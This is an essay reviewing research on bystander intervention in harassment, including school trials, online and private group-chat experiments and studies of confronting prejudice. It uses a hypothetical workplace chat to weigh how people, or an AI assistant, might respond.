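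### The Kentucky trial

The best evidence that bystander training protects potential targets comes from a trial of Green Dot. Researchers randomly assigned 13 Kentucky high schools to the programme and 13 to a control group. Educators in the programme group gave talks to the whole school and then trained students whom their peers looked up to. Students filled in anonymous surveys every spring from 2010 to 2014, and *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence Acceptance* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2018) draws on 73,044 usable surveys.

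*Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, a later analysis of the same trial, summarises earlier results showing that physical and psychological dating violence fell at the schools with the programme relative to the others, in students' reports of both committing and suffering it. It also cites work tracing part of the fall in sexual violence to changes in bystander behaviour and in how acceptable students found violence. *The Safe Sport Allies bystander training*, by a different team, notes that the trial's main outcome was violence, not bystander behaviour.

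Comparing whole schools was sensible because if Ruth learns to speak up, Marta benefits, and a study that compared Ruth with an untrained colleague would miss that. But the schools received a package of talks, peer influence and three tactics, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from people stepping into incidents. The programme also took years of work with hundreds of students in each school, so it's poor evidence about a single message in a six-person chat.

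The results for colleges are less certain. *Bystander Programs*, a critical review, noted that the response rate in one Green Dot evaluation was below 50%, which could bias the results if the students who skipped the survey differ from those who answered.

### Practising on a chatbot

*Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI* (Bae, Trenfield and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Boston College in which a chatbot trained students. The chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude models, explained the five tactics and then described an incident involving, for example, racism or pressure to drink. The student had to suggest at least three ways to respond, and the chatbot commented on each. One comparison group wrote journal entries about bystander intervention to a chatbot that gave no coaching, and another did nothing.

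The first experiment ran for four weeks, with a ten-minute session each week. The researchers had hoped to recruit 300 students but recruited 91. They assigned 19 to the training chatbot, of whom nine completed the second survey and five completed the last one. On a five-point scale, students' willingness to intervene rose 0.44 points more with the chatbot than with no training. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.041), and students who kept journals did about as well as those who used the chatbot.

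For the second experiment, Bae and colleagues recruited 120 students online and cut the training to two sessions, which kept far more of them to the end. According to the paper's text, confidence rose by about 13 points more on a 100-point scale among students who used the chatbot than among those who did nothing. But the paper's table of averages shows the untrained students slightly ahead at that point, with 69.5 against 69.1. The table lists the journal-writers at 57.6, so the researchers may have swapped the rows for the untrained students and the journal-writers. The difference between the chatbot and the journal was not significant here either.

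Neither experiment found a significant effect on whether students had actually intervened. Bae and colleagues also tested six outcomes at several points in time against two comparison groups, so a few comparisons would likely look significant by chance.

These experiments tested an AI as a coach for people who might intervene, so they don't show how well it would intervene itself. In Marta's case, an assistant could still offer coaching without posting anything to the group. Ruth typed a reply to Colin and deleted it, and she might have sent it if she could have tried out the wording in private. The Boston College results suggest that this could make her more confident, but they aren't yet evidence that she would send the reply.

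### Which tactic works best

No published trial appears to have compared the tactics of direct, distract, delegate and delay with one another. Trainers teach them together, so an evaluation can show whether the package changed behaviour but not which tactic was responsible. Kettrey and colleagues included only studies whose comparison group received no programme, and they called for trials that compare two programmes. Those trials would still compare only what people were taught. To compare tactics, researchers would have to randomly assign witnesses to respond in a particular way to similar incidents, then ask the targets how they were.

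The nearest thing to a comparison comes from bystanders' own accounts of what they did. Moschella-Smith and Banyard sorted these written accounts into direct, distract, delegate, physical action and distance. Bystanders who had confronted the perpetrator reported more negative feelings and more negative responses from other people. Those who had used distraction or distance, or had done several things instead of one, reported more positive feelings and responses.

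This fits Right To Be's warnings about direct intervention but supports them only weakly. The responses of "others" include the perpetrator's, and a man who has just been told to stop will often react badly even if he does stop. A tactic could therefore score worst on this measure even if it ended the harassment. Witnesses may also save confrontation for the most serious incidents, where they would have felt bad afterwards whatever they did.

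The experiment in *Does who you know affect how you act?* (2016) examined how a bystander's relationships affect the type of intervention they would choose in a case of campus sexual assault or partner violence. That helps predict what Tom might do for Marta, but the tactics bystanders prefer aren't necessarily useful.

People who have taken the training can still disagree about how to respond. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Considerations for Bystanders of Online Harm* describes a workshop on harm at work that taught the five tactics. Participants then discussed a group chat in which a few colleagues keep posting videos with misogynistic jokes and nobody objects. They could not agree whether to go to the manager, phone the senders, message them privately, object in the chat or reply with a passive-aggressive emoji. This is one participant's account of one workshop, but the case is very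 close to Marta's. An AI trained on the same advice would have no better basis for choosing.

### What targets say bystanders did

Hamby, Weber and colleagues (2016) studied the target's side in *What Difference Do Bystanders Make?*, surveying 1,703 adults and adolescents about ten kinds of victimisation. They asked whether anyone else was present, what that person did and whether the bystander stayed safe. They also asked about the victim's injuries, fear, disruption to daily routine and current mental health.

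Bystanders were present in 59% to 67% of incidents for most types of victimisation, but in only 17% of sexual ones. In violence between peers, they were usually friends or acquaintances. More bystanders made the situation better than made it worse, but the most common answer for all ten types was that the bystander had made no difference.

Hamby and colleagues' findings don't contradict Philpot and colleagues' street footage, in which somebody nearly always intervened. The footage showed attempts to intervene, whereas Hamby and colleagues asked victims about results. A person being shouted at also may not remember a bystander's gesture.

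Victims of peer violence often did better when a bystander had helped, and they consistently did better when the bystander had not been harmed or threatened. Hamby and colleagues conclude that programmes should teach people to stay safe while helping.

### Why these reports can't show cause

A survey can't separate the effect of help from the kind of incident that attracts it, so this result isn't proof that helping works. Camera footage and laboratory studies both suggest that people intervene more when an incident looks dangerous. Dangerous incidents also leave victims worse off, which can make useful help look harmful.

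Suppose there are 200 incidents, half of them mild and half severe. Bystanders help in 20% of the mild ones and 80% of the severe ones. Help always reduces the target's risk of lasting distress by a quarter.

| Incidents | Number | Targets with lasting distress |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, bystander helped | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Mild, nobody helped | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Severe, bystander helped | 80 | 36 (45%) |
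| Severe, nobody helped | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All, bystander helped | 100 | 39 (39%) |
| All, nobody helped | 100 | 28 (28%) |

Help improves outcomes in every incident, yet a survey that ignored severity would find that targets who received help were worse off than those who didn't, by 39% to 28%. Researchers can adjust for severity if they measure it well, but targets' recollections are a rough measure.

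Since Hamby and colleagues found better outcomes where bystanders helped, this bias may have led them to understate the benefit. Other biases would have the opposite effect. For example, people with good friends are more likely to have a helper nearby, and they probably recover better even without one. A related analysis, *Where are the helpful bystanders?* (Banyard, Weber and colleagues, 2016), found that victims with more support from friends and community were more likely to say that bystanders had been helpful. Supportive communities may produce better helpers, or people who feel supported may remember bystanders more kindly.

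Victims' judgements of whether a bystander helped are also circular, because victims already know how the incident ended. If Ruth speaks up for Marta and Colin apologises, Marta would call it help, but if he carries on, she might say the same message made no difference. The finding about unharmed bystanders has a similar weakness, because a violent attacker is dangerous to both the victim and the bystander.

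### How adolescents judge support from different people

An experiment can avoid these problems by showing everybody the same incident. In *When Is It Helpful to Get Involved?* (Leduc, Nagar and colleagues, 2024), 99 adolescents aged 13 to 17 each watched nine short videos of invented cyberbullying on Instagram. In every video, the target received public support from a bystander, who was a friend, an acquaintance or a made-up public figure.

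The researchers randomly assigned 52 participants to watch constructive support and 47 to watch aggressive support. Participants rated each response from −2 (very hurtful) to 2 (very helpful).

| Bystander's response | Acquaintance | Friend | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely asks the bully to stop | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| Shows empathy for the target | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gives the situation a positive spin | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
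| Calls out or exposes the bully | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Blames the bully's shortcomings | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Bites back at the bully | −0.27 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

Leduc and colleagues report in their abstract that participants found aggressive support from acquaintances harmful, but in their table only biting back has a negative average. Participants rated an acquaintance who exposed the bully about as helpful as one who showed empathy. Popular approval may therefore not steer bystanders, or an AI, away from retaliation.

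Polite requests to stop scored above 1 no matter who made them. When the bystander was an acquaintance, participants rated the request as significantly more helpful than empathy, though the paper prints the p-value as 0.4, presumably a typo for 0.04. Leduc and colleagues take this to mean that people who aren't close to the target do better to ask the bully to stop and leave emotional support to friends.

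An assistant isn't Marta's friend. Like the acquaintance in the experiment, it knows her slightly, and like the public figure, it has no personal tie to her, but participants did not rate a machine. The results suggest that a short, polite request from an assistant might be more welcome than an expression of sympathy, which may seem insincere from software.

That hint needs a lot of caution. The adolescents judged a fictional scene from the target's point of view, and the researchers hadn't recruited them as targets. They rated the response itself, with no real bully to ignore it or retaliate. Everything happened in public on Instagram, so the lower scores for empathy are weak evidence of how a private message asking Marta how she is would be received. The videos didn't include changing the subject or fetching a moderator, so the study can't show whether participants would have preferred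 those to a polite request.

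## Studies of witnesses online and in private group chats

Researchers who study online witnesses usually show people an invented incident on a screen and ask what they would do. Most of these incidents are set on public or semi-public pages. Private chats have received less attention, although 39% of young people in a 2022 German survey had come across hateful content in them, as Josupeit reports in *Should I Speak or Should I Go?* (2026).

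### How many others have seen the post

Obermaier, Fawzi and Koch (2016), in *Bystanding or standing by?*, tested the bystander effect with a screenshot of a university Facebook group. A member called Michi asked for lecture notes. Another member replied with a string of insults, said that Michi had no business at university and urged everyone else to complain too. A line above the posts showed how many members had already seen them. Students imagined that they belonged to the group but knew neither person, then rated on five-point scales how responsible they felt for helping Michi and whether they would intervene.

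In the first experiment, with 66 students, the line showed either 24 or 5,025 viewers. The number had no detectable effect on how responsible the students felt or how willing they were to intervene. However, the students considered 24 a fairly large audience, so the experiment had no condition with only a few witnesses. For the second experiment, with 266 students, Obermaier and colleagues added audiences of 2 and 224. They also wrote a milder reply that sneered at Michi's excuse for missing the lecture.

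| Members who had already seen the posts | Average feeling of responsibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 |
| 24 | 1.95 |
| 224 | 2.37 |
| 5,025 | 2.12 |

Students felt less responsible when 24 or 5,025 people had seen the posts than when two had. But they did not feel reliably less responsible with 224 viewers than with two, which is odd if people simply divide responsibility among everyone present. In a comparison of only the smallest and largest audiences, students in the large audience felt less responsible, and students who felt less responsible were less willing to step in. Apart from this link through responsibility, audience size had no effect on willingness.

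This is fairly weak evidence for a bystander effect on Facebook. Obermaier and colleagues chose the two-way comparison after seeing that responsibility didn't fall steadily. They also excluded 174 of the 440 students they had recruited because those students couldn't recall the number of viewers to within about 20%. People who never notice the number can hardly react to it, so the effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated it.

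Marta's chat has only four bystanders, so the experiment's audience of two is the closest match, and Ruth should feel about as responsible as anyone in the experiment. But witnesses in the experiment knew only how many others there were, while Ruth already has Tom in mind as the person to leave it to.

### Severity and blame

The harsher reply made students more willing to intervene, but only indirectly. They rated it as more of an emergency than the milder one (3.51 against 2.91 out of 5). Students who saw more of an emergency felt more responsible, and those who felt more responsible were more willing to intervene. Seeing an emergency did not raise willingness in any other way. This matches the order of Latané and Darley's steps, but the researchers varied only the severity and the audience. The links between seeing an emergency, feeling responsible and being willing to intervene are correlations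 between answers to the same questionnaire.

Severity and audience had about equally large effects in opposite directions. This puts targets of mild abuse at a disadvantage, because a witness who doesn't see an emergency may never consider whether they are responsible for helping.

A witness may also decide that the target deserved the abuse. Koehler and Weber (2018), in *Do I really need to help?!*, designed an incident to invite that reaction. They told 240 German-speaking participants (average age 21) that a pupil called Thomas was unpopular and that classmates often joked about his hygiene. After he wore the same T-shirt for several days, five classmates posted comments on his Facebook page. About half the participants read only insults, while the others also read threats, including a comment telling Thomas to go and die.

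Participants rated the version with threats as more severe (4.70 versus 4.43 out of 5). Those who found the incident more severe blamed Thomas, the target, less, and those who blamed him less were more willing to help. Koehler and Weber conclude that targets of seemingly minor abuse are at particular risk of being blamed instead of supported.

However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed Thomas or how willing they were to help him. The effect of severity appears only when the analysis traces it through participants' own judgements, and it is unclear which judgement influenced the other. Someone who dislikes Thomas might blame him first and then call the insults harmless. Blame was also low in both groups, at just over 2 out of 5, even though the story was designed to provoke it.

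Koehler and Weber averaged people's willingness to help in several ways, from consoling Thomas in private to confronting the bullies in public. Averaging is justified because people who were willing to help in one way tended to be willing to help in the others, but it means the experiment can't show which kind of help a more severe incident encourages.

Colin's imitations are milder than anything Thomas read. Anil might think the imitations are harmless, or that Marta should have typed her messages if she didn't want people to comment on her voice. An AI that learned to judge harassment by how strong the language is would also overlook them.

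### A racist meme in a birthday chat

Josupeit's experiment is much closer to Marta's situation. In October 2023 she recruited 1,090 German-speaking adults through an online research panel. Their average age was about 50, and 63% had a university degree. They imagined joining a chat with five other people to organise a birthday party. WhatsApp-style screenshots showed a member posting two harmless memes and then a racist one that likened Black children to apes. The participants imagined checking their phones a day later.

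One of the two things Josupeit varied was how close the participant was to the group. In the close version, the party was for one of the participant's best friends, the participant knew almost everyone in the chat, and they would all meet in a few days. In the distant version, the host was a new colleague whom the participant had never met, the others were strangers, and the participant couldn't attend.

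The study also varied how the group responded to the racist meme. Either nobody commented, two members did, or all four remaining members did. Josupeit kept the comments deliberately bland. One called the picture "a bit off the mark", and another said it wasn't so bad as long as it stayed in the group. When all four commented, a third called it dark humour, and a fourth found it violent but added that everyone is different.

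Participants then rated how likely they were to make each of several responses, from 1 ("in no case") to 7 ("in any case").

| What the others did | Would comment, distant group | Would comment, close group | Would leave, distant group | Would leave, close group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody commented | 3.46 | 4.44 | 5.17 | 4.00 |
| Two commented | 3.47 | 4.45 | 5.40 | 3.76 |
| All four commented | 3.62 | 4.63 | 5.29 | 3.74 |

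Closeness raised the intention to comment by about one point and lowered the intention to leave by about one and a half. People in the distant group were much more inclined to leave than to comment, while those in the close group were more inclined to comment. The pattern held when Josupeit controlled for age, gender, experience of discrimination and how participants judged a similar racist meme.

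Answers on commenting were U-shaped. Many people were sure they would comment, many were sure they would not, and few were close to the average.

How the rest of the group behaved made no significant difference to people's intention to comment, in either the close or the distant version. Josupeit had expected people to comment more when everyone else did, especially among friends. Her sample was twice the size she had calculated she needed to detect a fairly small effect, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result.

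### What the missing group effect means

The experiment tested only whether people copy the act of commenting, so it doesn't show that witnesses in a private chat ignore one another. None of the comments plainly opposed the meme, and two of the four excused it. A participant who saw all four could have read them as an awkward objection or as a group making excuses for a friend. Josupeit acknowledges that the exchange might have looked like an attempt at justification, and she found that people who considered the others' reactions acceptable were less inclined to comment. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when one member clearly tells another to stop.

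Seeing others comment may make commenting seem normal but make another comment seem unnecessary, and these two influences could also have cancelled out. Josupeit suggests this herself, and the results can't rule it out.

She also measured the intention to comment without specifying what the comment would say, so someone who planned to write "very funny" would have scored as high as someone who planned to object. Most participants probably disapproved of the meme, since leaving was the response they rated most likely overall, but a higher score in the close group does not necessarily mean a greater willingness to defend anyone.

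Other research suggests that the tone of other members' messages could matter. Josupeit cites an experiment by Kreuder and colleagues with simulated WhatsApp chats, in which young adults were almost twice as likely to go along with cyber-aggression when their peers responded aggressively as when the peers were friendly or humorous. Unlike these peers, Josupeit's were deliberately bland, so the two results are compatible if people pay more attention to what others think than to how many of them post. Josupeit also cites laboratory work by Koudenburg and colleagues suggesting that people may take silence after a remark as mild approval.

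Josupeit's participants saw silence and lukewarm comments but never laughter, so her study doesn't show whether Ruth would be less likely to object after Jess and Tom had joined in.

Her incident also had no apparent target in the chat, as the meme demeaned Black people in general. Marta, however, is a member of her chat, reads every reply and has already asked Colin to stop. Her presence might make the others more willing to defend her, or more worried about embarrassing her.

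### Why closeness might help

Josupeit's close group differed from the distant one in several ways, including friendship, familiarity and the prospect of meeting soon. Participants also found the close scenario easier to imagine and more like something that had happened to them. Any of these differences could have made them more willing to comment.

One explanation she tested was that the close group mattered more to participants. They did rate it as more important, but this accounted for only about a quarter of the effect on commenting and a third of the effect on leaving, so it can't be the main explanation. Even the close group scored only 2.81 out of 5 for importance, perhaps because a birthday chat doesn't matter much to anyone.

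In interviews by Emilija Gagrčin, which Josupeit cites, people said uncivil remarks irritated them more when they came from friends and made them feel more responsible for stepping in. Some saw it as their job to educate their friends.

Only people who are friends with the harasser have that motive. "I expected better from you" would carry no weight coming from an assistant, however well it imitated the tone. Josupeit's results also suggest that an assistant that stays quiet to give people a chance to respond can less safely rely on them in a chat of near-strangers, where people would sooner leave than comment.

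A project team falls between her two groups. Ruth will see Colin tomorrow and can't leave the chat without losing track of the work, but she isn't his best friend.

### How young adults say they decide

Scales don't show how people weigh one response against another. *To intervene or not to intervene*, by Davidovic, Talbot and colleagues, drew on eight focus groups that professional facilitators held with 67 people aged 18 to 25 in two British urban areas. The groups met before the COVID-19 pandemic and discussed harassment on social media generally, not in private chats.

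Participants said they would act at once on death threats or a risk of suicide, and most would want to step in over racism or sexual violence. In less serious cases, they struggled to tell abuse from banter, particularly between strangers. One participant recalled an incident that hadn't seemed bad at the time, but afterwards it was "blindingly obvious" that they should have stopped it. Participants might let a single nasty comment pass, but thought someone who kept making them should be reported.

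They also felt that the moment to respond passes quickly. One said they would respond "quite quickly or not at all", and others assumed that somebody had dealt with an older post or that the target had moved on. These assumptions are weak in a private chat, where the same few people can still see the message and Marta will open the thread again in the morning.

In every focus group, participants said they were far more likely to help a friend than a stranger. This was partly out of affection and partly because knowing the target let them judge whether a remark would hurt and what kind of help would be welcome. Someone who knew a friend was insecure about their appearance, for example, would recognise an insult about it as serious. An assistant would need that sort of knowledge too, although Marta's request to Colin supplies some of it.

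Other witnesses had mixed effects. Some participants found it hard to write the first comment against a crowd. Others saw little point in objecting after 20 people already had. Both views fit Josupeit's suggestion that the influences may offset each other.

### Why they preferred to act in private

Very few participants wanted to confront anyone publicly. They expected the abuse to turn on them, worried about looking foolish if they lost the argument, and thought that people who did so could come across as busybodies. They also feared making things worse for the target by drawing attention to the abuse. They preferred to report it anonymously or to message the target privately, where they might comfort the target, suggest ignoring the abuse, make light of the harasser or ask permission to reply publicly. Some would also recruit other people to report the post.

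These preferences correspond roughly to delegate and delay. Several of the reasons behind them depend on a large audience. One participant imagined thousands of people watching, with "10 million different views", whereas Ruth has an audience of five. However, she can't report Colin anonymously, because if the manager speaks to him he will know that one of a handful of people complained.

Participants also found reporting unsatisfying. Platforms sent automated replies and rarely told them what happened next, and one participant called the process "the most empty thing ever". A manager or group administrator could reply personally.

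Private support can embarrass the target, a risk the usual advice overlooks. One participant who had been a target felt worse after messages such as "Hope you're okay" because they showed her who had seen the abuse. She found the embarrassment among the hardest parts. This is one person's experience, but it applies directly to delay, which trainers often present as the gentlest tactic. The effect should be weaker in Marta's chat, since she already knows who is in it. It could be stronger if the message came from somebody outside the chat, because Marta would then learn that other people knew.

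### What sets a private group apart

Josupeit describes private chats as groups that people usually join through existing relationships and that outsiders can't read. These features change a witness's position in several ways, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Feature | In a private group | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Known members | The witness usually knows the harasser, the target and the other witnesses | Josupeit found that closeness to the group raised the intention to comment |
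| Lasting ties | They will meet again, at work or at a party | Josupeit included this in closeness, so its separate effect is unknown |
| Visible silence | With few members, people can tell who read a message and said nothing | Josupeit compared silence with bland comments and found no difference in the intention to comment, but nobody in her scenarios could be called out for silence |
| Cost of leaving | Others notice, and the person may lose friends or practical information | Josupeit measured the intention to leave but did not vary what leaving would cost |
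| Target present | The target reads every reply and every silence | Not tested in Josupeit's experiment |

The effect of visible silence is the least certain. Obermaier and colleagues told students how many people had seen a post, but the students and the other viewers were all anonymous. In a small chat, members can work out who has read the thread. That might shame a silent reader into speaking, or it might lead others to conclude that the reader approves. Davidovic and colleagues cite an old study by Patrick Markey of 400 public chat groups, in which people got more help when they addressed a request to somebody by name than when they asked everyone. The study concerned requests for help, not harassment, but members of a small chat can also address someone by name.

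Witnesses can hardly respond to harassment by leaving a public page, because nobody notices that one reader has gone. Leaving a private chat can express disapproval, but it can also remove the member most likely to object and give the harasser a friendlier audience. If Ruth left, Marta would be in a chat with Colin, Anil and two people who laughed.

Privacy may also affect how serious an incident seems. Arató, Németh and Macaulay (2026), in *To Ignore, to Join in, or to Intervene?*, gave 314 Hungarian high-school students invented cyberbullying incidents that were public, semi-public or private. The incidents also varied in whether the bully was anonymous, whether the abuse was written or visual, and whether the target was upset. Students judged public incidents, visual incidents and those that upset the target to be the most severe. A private, written message from a known person would therefore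 tend to look minor. Colin's imitations were typed and came from a known person, and a chat of six is fairly private.

In almost every version, the most likely responses were ignoring the incident and giving the target emotional support. The setting, combined with the student's own characteristics, influenced the other responses but not emotional support, which depended on the student's empathy, tendency to excuse bullying and desire to look good. Comforting a target in private may therefore be the response that carries over most easily from public pages to private chats, at least in what people say they would do.

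### The gap between saying and doing

Nearly all of these studies measure what people say they would do. Koehler and Weber cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.47 between intentions and behaviour across many kinds of action. If half of all witnesses said they would act and half did act, that correlation would mean that about 74% of those who said they would act did so, as did about 26% of those who said they wouldn't. In that case, stated intentions would help predict behaviour but would be wrong for about one person in four.

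Intentions can also correlate with behavior even if everyone does much less than they claim, because the people with the strongest intentions could still be the most likely to act. Observed rates of helping online are low. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 68% of people noticed cyberbullying and only 10% intervened directly. In the experiments by Obermaier and colleagues, average willingness to intervene was close to the middle of the scale. These results aren't directly comparable, partly because the 10% leaves out private support, but they suggest that people help less than they say they will.

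One reason is that the experiments skip steps. A participant who is shown a screenshot can't miss the abuse, but Anil, who has muted the chat, might. Obermaier and colleagues say they deliberately left out the steps of noticing and deciding how to help. Jia and colleagues surveyed 1,025 Chinese students and found that those who mostly defended targets scored lowest of all groups on noticing bullying but highest on the four later steps. People who are ready to help may therefore miss the incident.

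A second reason is that an imagined intervention carries no risk. This could distort the finding about closeness in particular, because saying on a questionnaire that one would challenge a close friend does not endanger the friendship. In a real chat, closeness might increase both the wish to speak and the risk of doing so. Josupeit argues, citing earlier research, that factors which change intentions usually change behaviour as well. This is reasonable for the direction of an effect, but less so when the factor also changes the risk of intervening.

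Yu, Liu and Bao (2026), in *The Influencing Factors of Bystander Behaviors in Cyberbullying among College Students*, argue for a new experiment partly because participants may report an intention and never act on it, and few studies clearly separate the two. They showed 200 Chinese students videos of cyberbullying and varied its severity, how much the target had disclosed about themselves, and whether the target was a stranger or a friend.

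Students responded more positively to friends, and friendship explained about a quarter of the variation in their responses. They also responded more positively to targets who had disclosed less. Friendship made no significant difference in one case, when the abuse was mild and the target had disclosed a lot. Perhaps students felt that such a friend had invited the abuse, which would fit Koehler and Weber's account of blame.

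Yu and colleagues call these responses behaviour, but their abstract reports no separate result for intentions, so it gives no estimate of how many students who meant to help did so. The students were also reacting to videos, so no harasser could answer back. A direct test would record what people say they would do and, later, what they do in a live chat they believe is real. Such a test would have to deceive people and expose them to abuse, and both Obermaier and colleagues and Koehler and Weber mention ethical objections to it.

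The same gap could appear with an AI assistant. A developer can describe Marta's chat to a model and ask how it would respond, and the model may write a sensible message to Colin. That answer is like a questionnaire response, because the developer has already picked out the two messages that matter from among 80 about banners and printers. A better test would put the assistant in the full thread, without asking it about harassment, and record whether it does anything.

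## How harassers and onlookers respond when somebody speaks up

Suppose Ruth sends the message she deleted, asking Colin to leave Marta's accent alone. Colin, Marta, the two people who laughed and the one who said nothing will all react. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions separately. Some confront people about a prejudiced remark and measure how those people then behave. Others show onlookers an objection and ask what they think of the offender or the objector, or whether they would act themselves.

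### What confronted people feel and do next

In 2006, the psychologists Czopp, Monteith and Mark published experiments in which White participants looked at photographs of people with short descriptions and made an inference about each person. For example, "This person can be found behind bars", next to a photograph of a Black person, could describe a criminal or a bartender. In a typed conversation, a partner then told the participant that some of their answers about the Black people were stereotypical.

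After being confronted, participants gave fewer stereotypical answers and expressed less racist attitudes. Ashburn-Nardo, Morris and Goodwin (2008), in *The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) Model*, report that the change carried over to a later, seemingly unrelated set of tasks. Confronted participants also did better than people rebuked for something unrelated to prejudice, so the improvement didn't come merely from being told off.

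People who were confronted also felt worse about themselves. Monteith argues that a rebuke makes people notice a gap between how they behaved and how they think they should behave. They feel guilty, go over the incident in their minds and hold back next time. Several experiments have found that confronted people feel more guilt and brood more, and that these reactions partly explain their later improvement.

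*Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) combined 91 results from 36 separate samples. On average, people who had been confronted showed 0.54 standard deviations less bias than people who had not. With that difference, about 71% of confronted people would show less bias than the average unconfronted person.

| What researchers measured afterwards | Number of results | Average reduction in bias, in standard deviations |
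|---|---|---|
| Using or endorsing stereotypes | 45 | 0.71 |
| Behaviour, such as using racial slurs | 10 | 0.50 |
| Intending to watch for one's own bias | 10 | 0.41 |
| Prejudiced beliefs | 22 | 0.06, not significant |

A rebuke therefore seems to change what people let themselves say more than what they believe. That would be enough for Marta, who needs Colin to stop typing out her accent, whatever he thinks of it. But the results on behaviour come from only two studies.

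The effect also varies widely around the average. Wood and colleagues estimate that in a new setting it could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction in bias of 1.34 to an increase of 0.27. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, confrontation would make people more biased in about one setting in eleven.

Nobody yet knows which settings those are. One possibility comes from Monteith's theory, which predicts that a rebuke works only if the person accepts that they behaved in a biased way. Wood and colleagues found no study that had tested this directly. Colin may well not accept that his behavior was biased. He could say that he was copying a funny voice note and that two people laughed.

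These experiments differ from Marta's chat in other ways. Most participants were young, White and American, and most researchers measured bias within minutes. The participants had usually slipped into a stereotype during a task that invited one, whereas Colin repeated his joke after Marta had asked him to stop. Only three of the studies that Wood and colleagues combined had anyone confront the participant in front of other people. The average effect in those was 0.30, which was neither reliably different from zero nor reliably smaller than the effect in private. Wood and colleagues suggest that objecting in front of others could give stronger proof that the group disapproves, but could also make the offender defensive.

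People who are confronted like the person who objected less, but Monteith wrote in a guest post for Social Change Lab that this dislike doesn't "interfere in the least with bias reduction". So Colin could be cold to Ruth for a month and still stop mocking Marta. People may also overestimate the danger of making things worse. Kroeper's doctoral thesis, *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, describes a mismatch between what people expect a confrontation to do and what confronted people experience.

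Confronting someone over one stereotype may also reduce their other biases. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, White participants whom researchers confronted over a stereotype of Black people later showed less bias towards Latino people and women as well.

### Objections from targets and from allies

In this research, an ally is someone who objects to a prejudiced remark without belonging to the group it insults. Several experiments suggest that people listen to allies more readily than to members of the insulted group.

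In a 2003 study by Czopp and Monteith, White participants imagined being confronted over a prejudiced response. They expected to feel guiltier and more disappointed in themselves if the confronter was White than if the confronter was Black. In a 2010 study by Rasinski and Czopp, White participants watched a video of a debate in which one speaker challenged another over a racially biased remark. They found a White challenger more persuasive and less rude than a Black one. Kaiser and Miller found in 2001 that people tend to see members of a mistreated group as complainers when they claim discrimination.

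*Confronting prejudice* (2012) reports an experiment that linked these findings. First, 193 psychology students took a fake computer test. About half of them then read on screen that they had taken 409 milliseconds to recognise words about intelligence after seeing Black faces and 205 milliseconds after seeing White ones, which supposedly showed an unconscious bias. Next, they read an essay called "Are You Part of the Problem?", with a photograph of its supposed author. The other half did the same, but with women and men in place of Black and White people.

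Students accepted the message about racism more when the author in the photograph was White than when the author was Black. They also saw the Black author as more of a complainer, and this impression statistically accounted for most of the gap in acceptance. The gap was modest and only just significant. When the essay was about sexism, students dismissed the message regardless of the author's sex. In an earlier study cited in the same paper, men who imagined being confronted over subtle sexism found it "laughable".

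However, people who accept a rebuke do not necessarily change, and rebukes from allies and from members of the insulted group reduce later bias by about the same amount. Wood and colleagues found average reductions of 0.64 standard deviations for allies and 0.56 for members of the insulted group, which is not a significant difference. One explanation they discuss is that people see members of the insulted group as biased but expert, and the two impressions cancel out.

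Wood and colleagues found no study in which the actual target did the confronting. The Black or female confronters were bystanders who belonged to the targeted group. So this research can't show why Marta's own request failed, but it suggests that Colin might dismiss it as oversensitivity and be slower to say that of Ruth.

An assistant has no race or sex and no obvious stake in the matter, so Colin could hardly call it a complainer on Marta's side. That may not help much. In 38 of the results that Wood and colleagues combined, a computer gave people the feedback on their bias, and the reduction was 0.55, about the same as with human confronters. But those computers reported privately on a test the person had just taken, rather than interrupting a joke among colleagues. Wood and colleagues also cite research showing that people often react defensively to such feedback when it contradicts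 what they believe about themselves.

### One rebuke compared with ten

Onlookers judge a rebuke partly by how many other people are making similar ones. Stanford News (2018) described laboratory studies by Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, who showed people offensive social media posts together with the angry replies. An individual reply condemning a post seemed legitimate and even admirable to observers. When there were many such replies, observers felt more sympathy for the offender, and the people objecting began to look like bullies.

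The Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire* reports that observers had more sympathy for someone whose post drew ten angry replies than for someone whose post drew two, even if the researchers had described the poster as a white supremacist. The effect disappeared when participants had to write an angry reply of their own, which suggests that people who join a pile-on don't notice when it has become excessive.

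Discover Magazine reported that disapproval of the angry replies rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, which is fairly small, and that the main result had replicated several times. A real pile-on can involve hundreds of people and might have a larger effect, though the experiments didn't test that.

In later experiments, Sawaoka and Monin found that seeing a larger number of angry replies made observers both angrier at the offender and more sympathetic to them, and that these two feelings pushed observers' judgments in opposite directions. Sawaoka concludes in *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds* that collective outrage may lose some of its power to persuade.

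Marta's chat is too small to produce ten objectors. If Ruth and Anil both objected, an assistant's rebuke would be the third, or the fourth counting Marta's own request, which is closer to the experiment's milder condition than to its harsher one. But the observers in the experiment were judging strangers on a public site. In a chat of six people, four messages against Colin within ten minutes would come from the assistant and most of the people who aren't laughing, and Jess and Tom might well feel sorry for him. None of these experiments tested a small group, so it is unclear how many objections it would take for onlookers to sympathize with the harasser.

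The finding suggests that an assistant should judge its message by what is already in the thread. A polite request to stop would look reasonable to a developer evaluating it alone, as it does to a person writing one, but its effect depends on what others have said. If nobody except Marta has objected, an assistant's request shows that somebody else disapproves. If Ruth has already made the point clearly, the same request tells Colin and the others little they don't know, and makes it look more as if everyone is against Colin. An assistant that answers every message Colin sends in his own defence could produce a pile-on by itself.

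### What onlookers do after somebody replies

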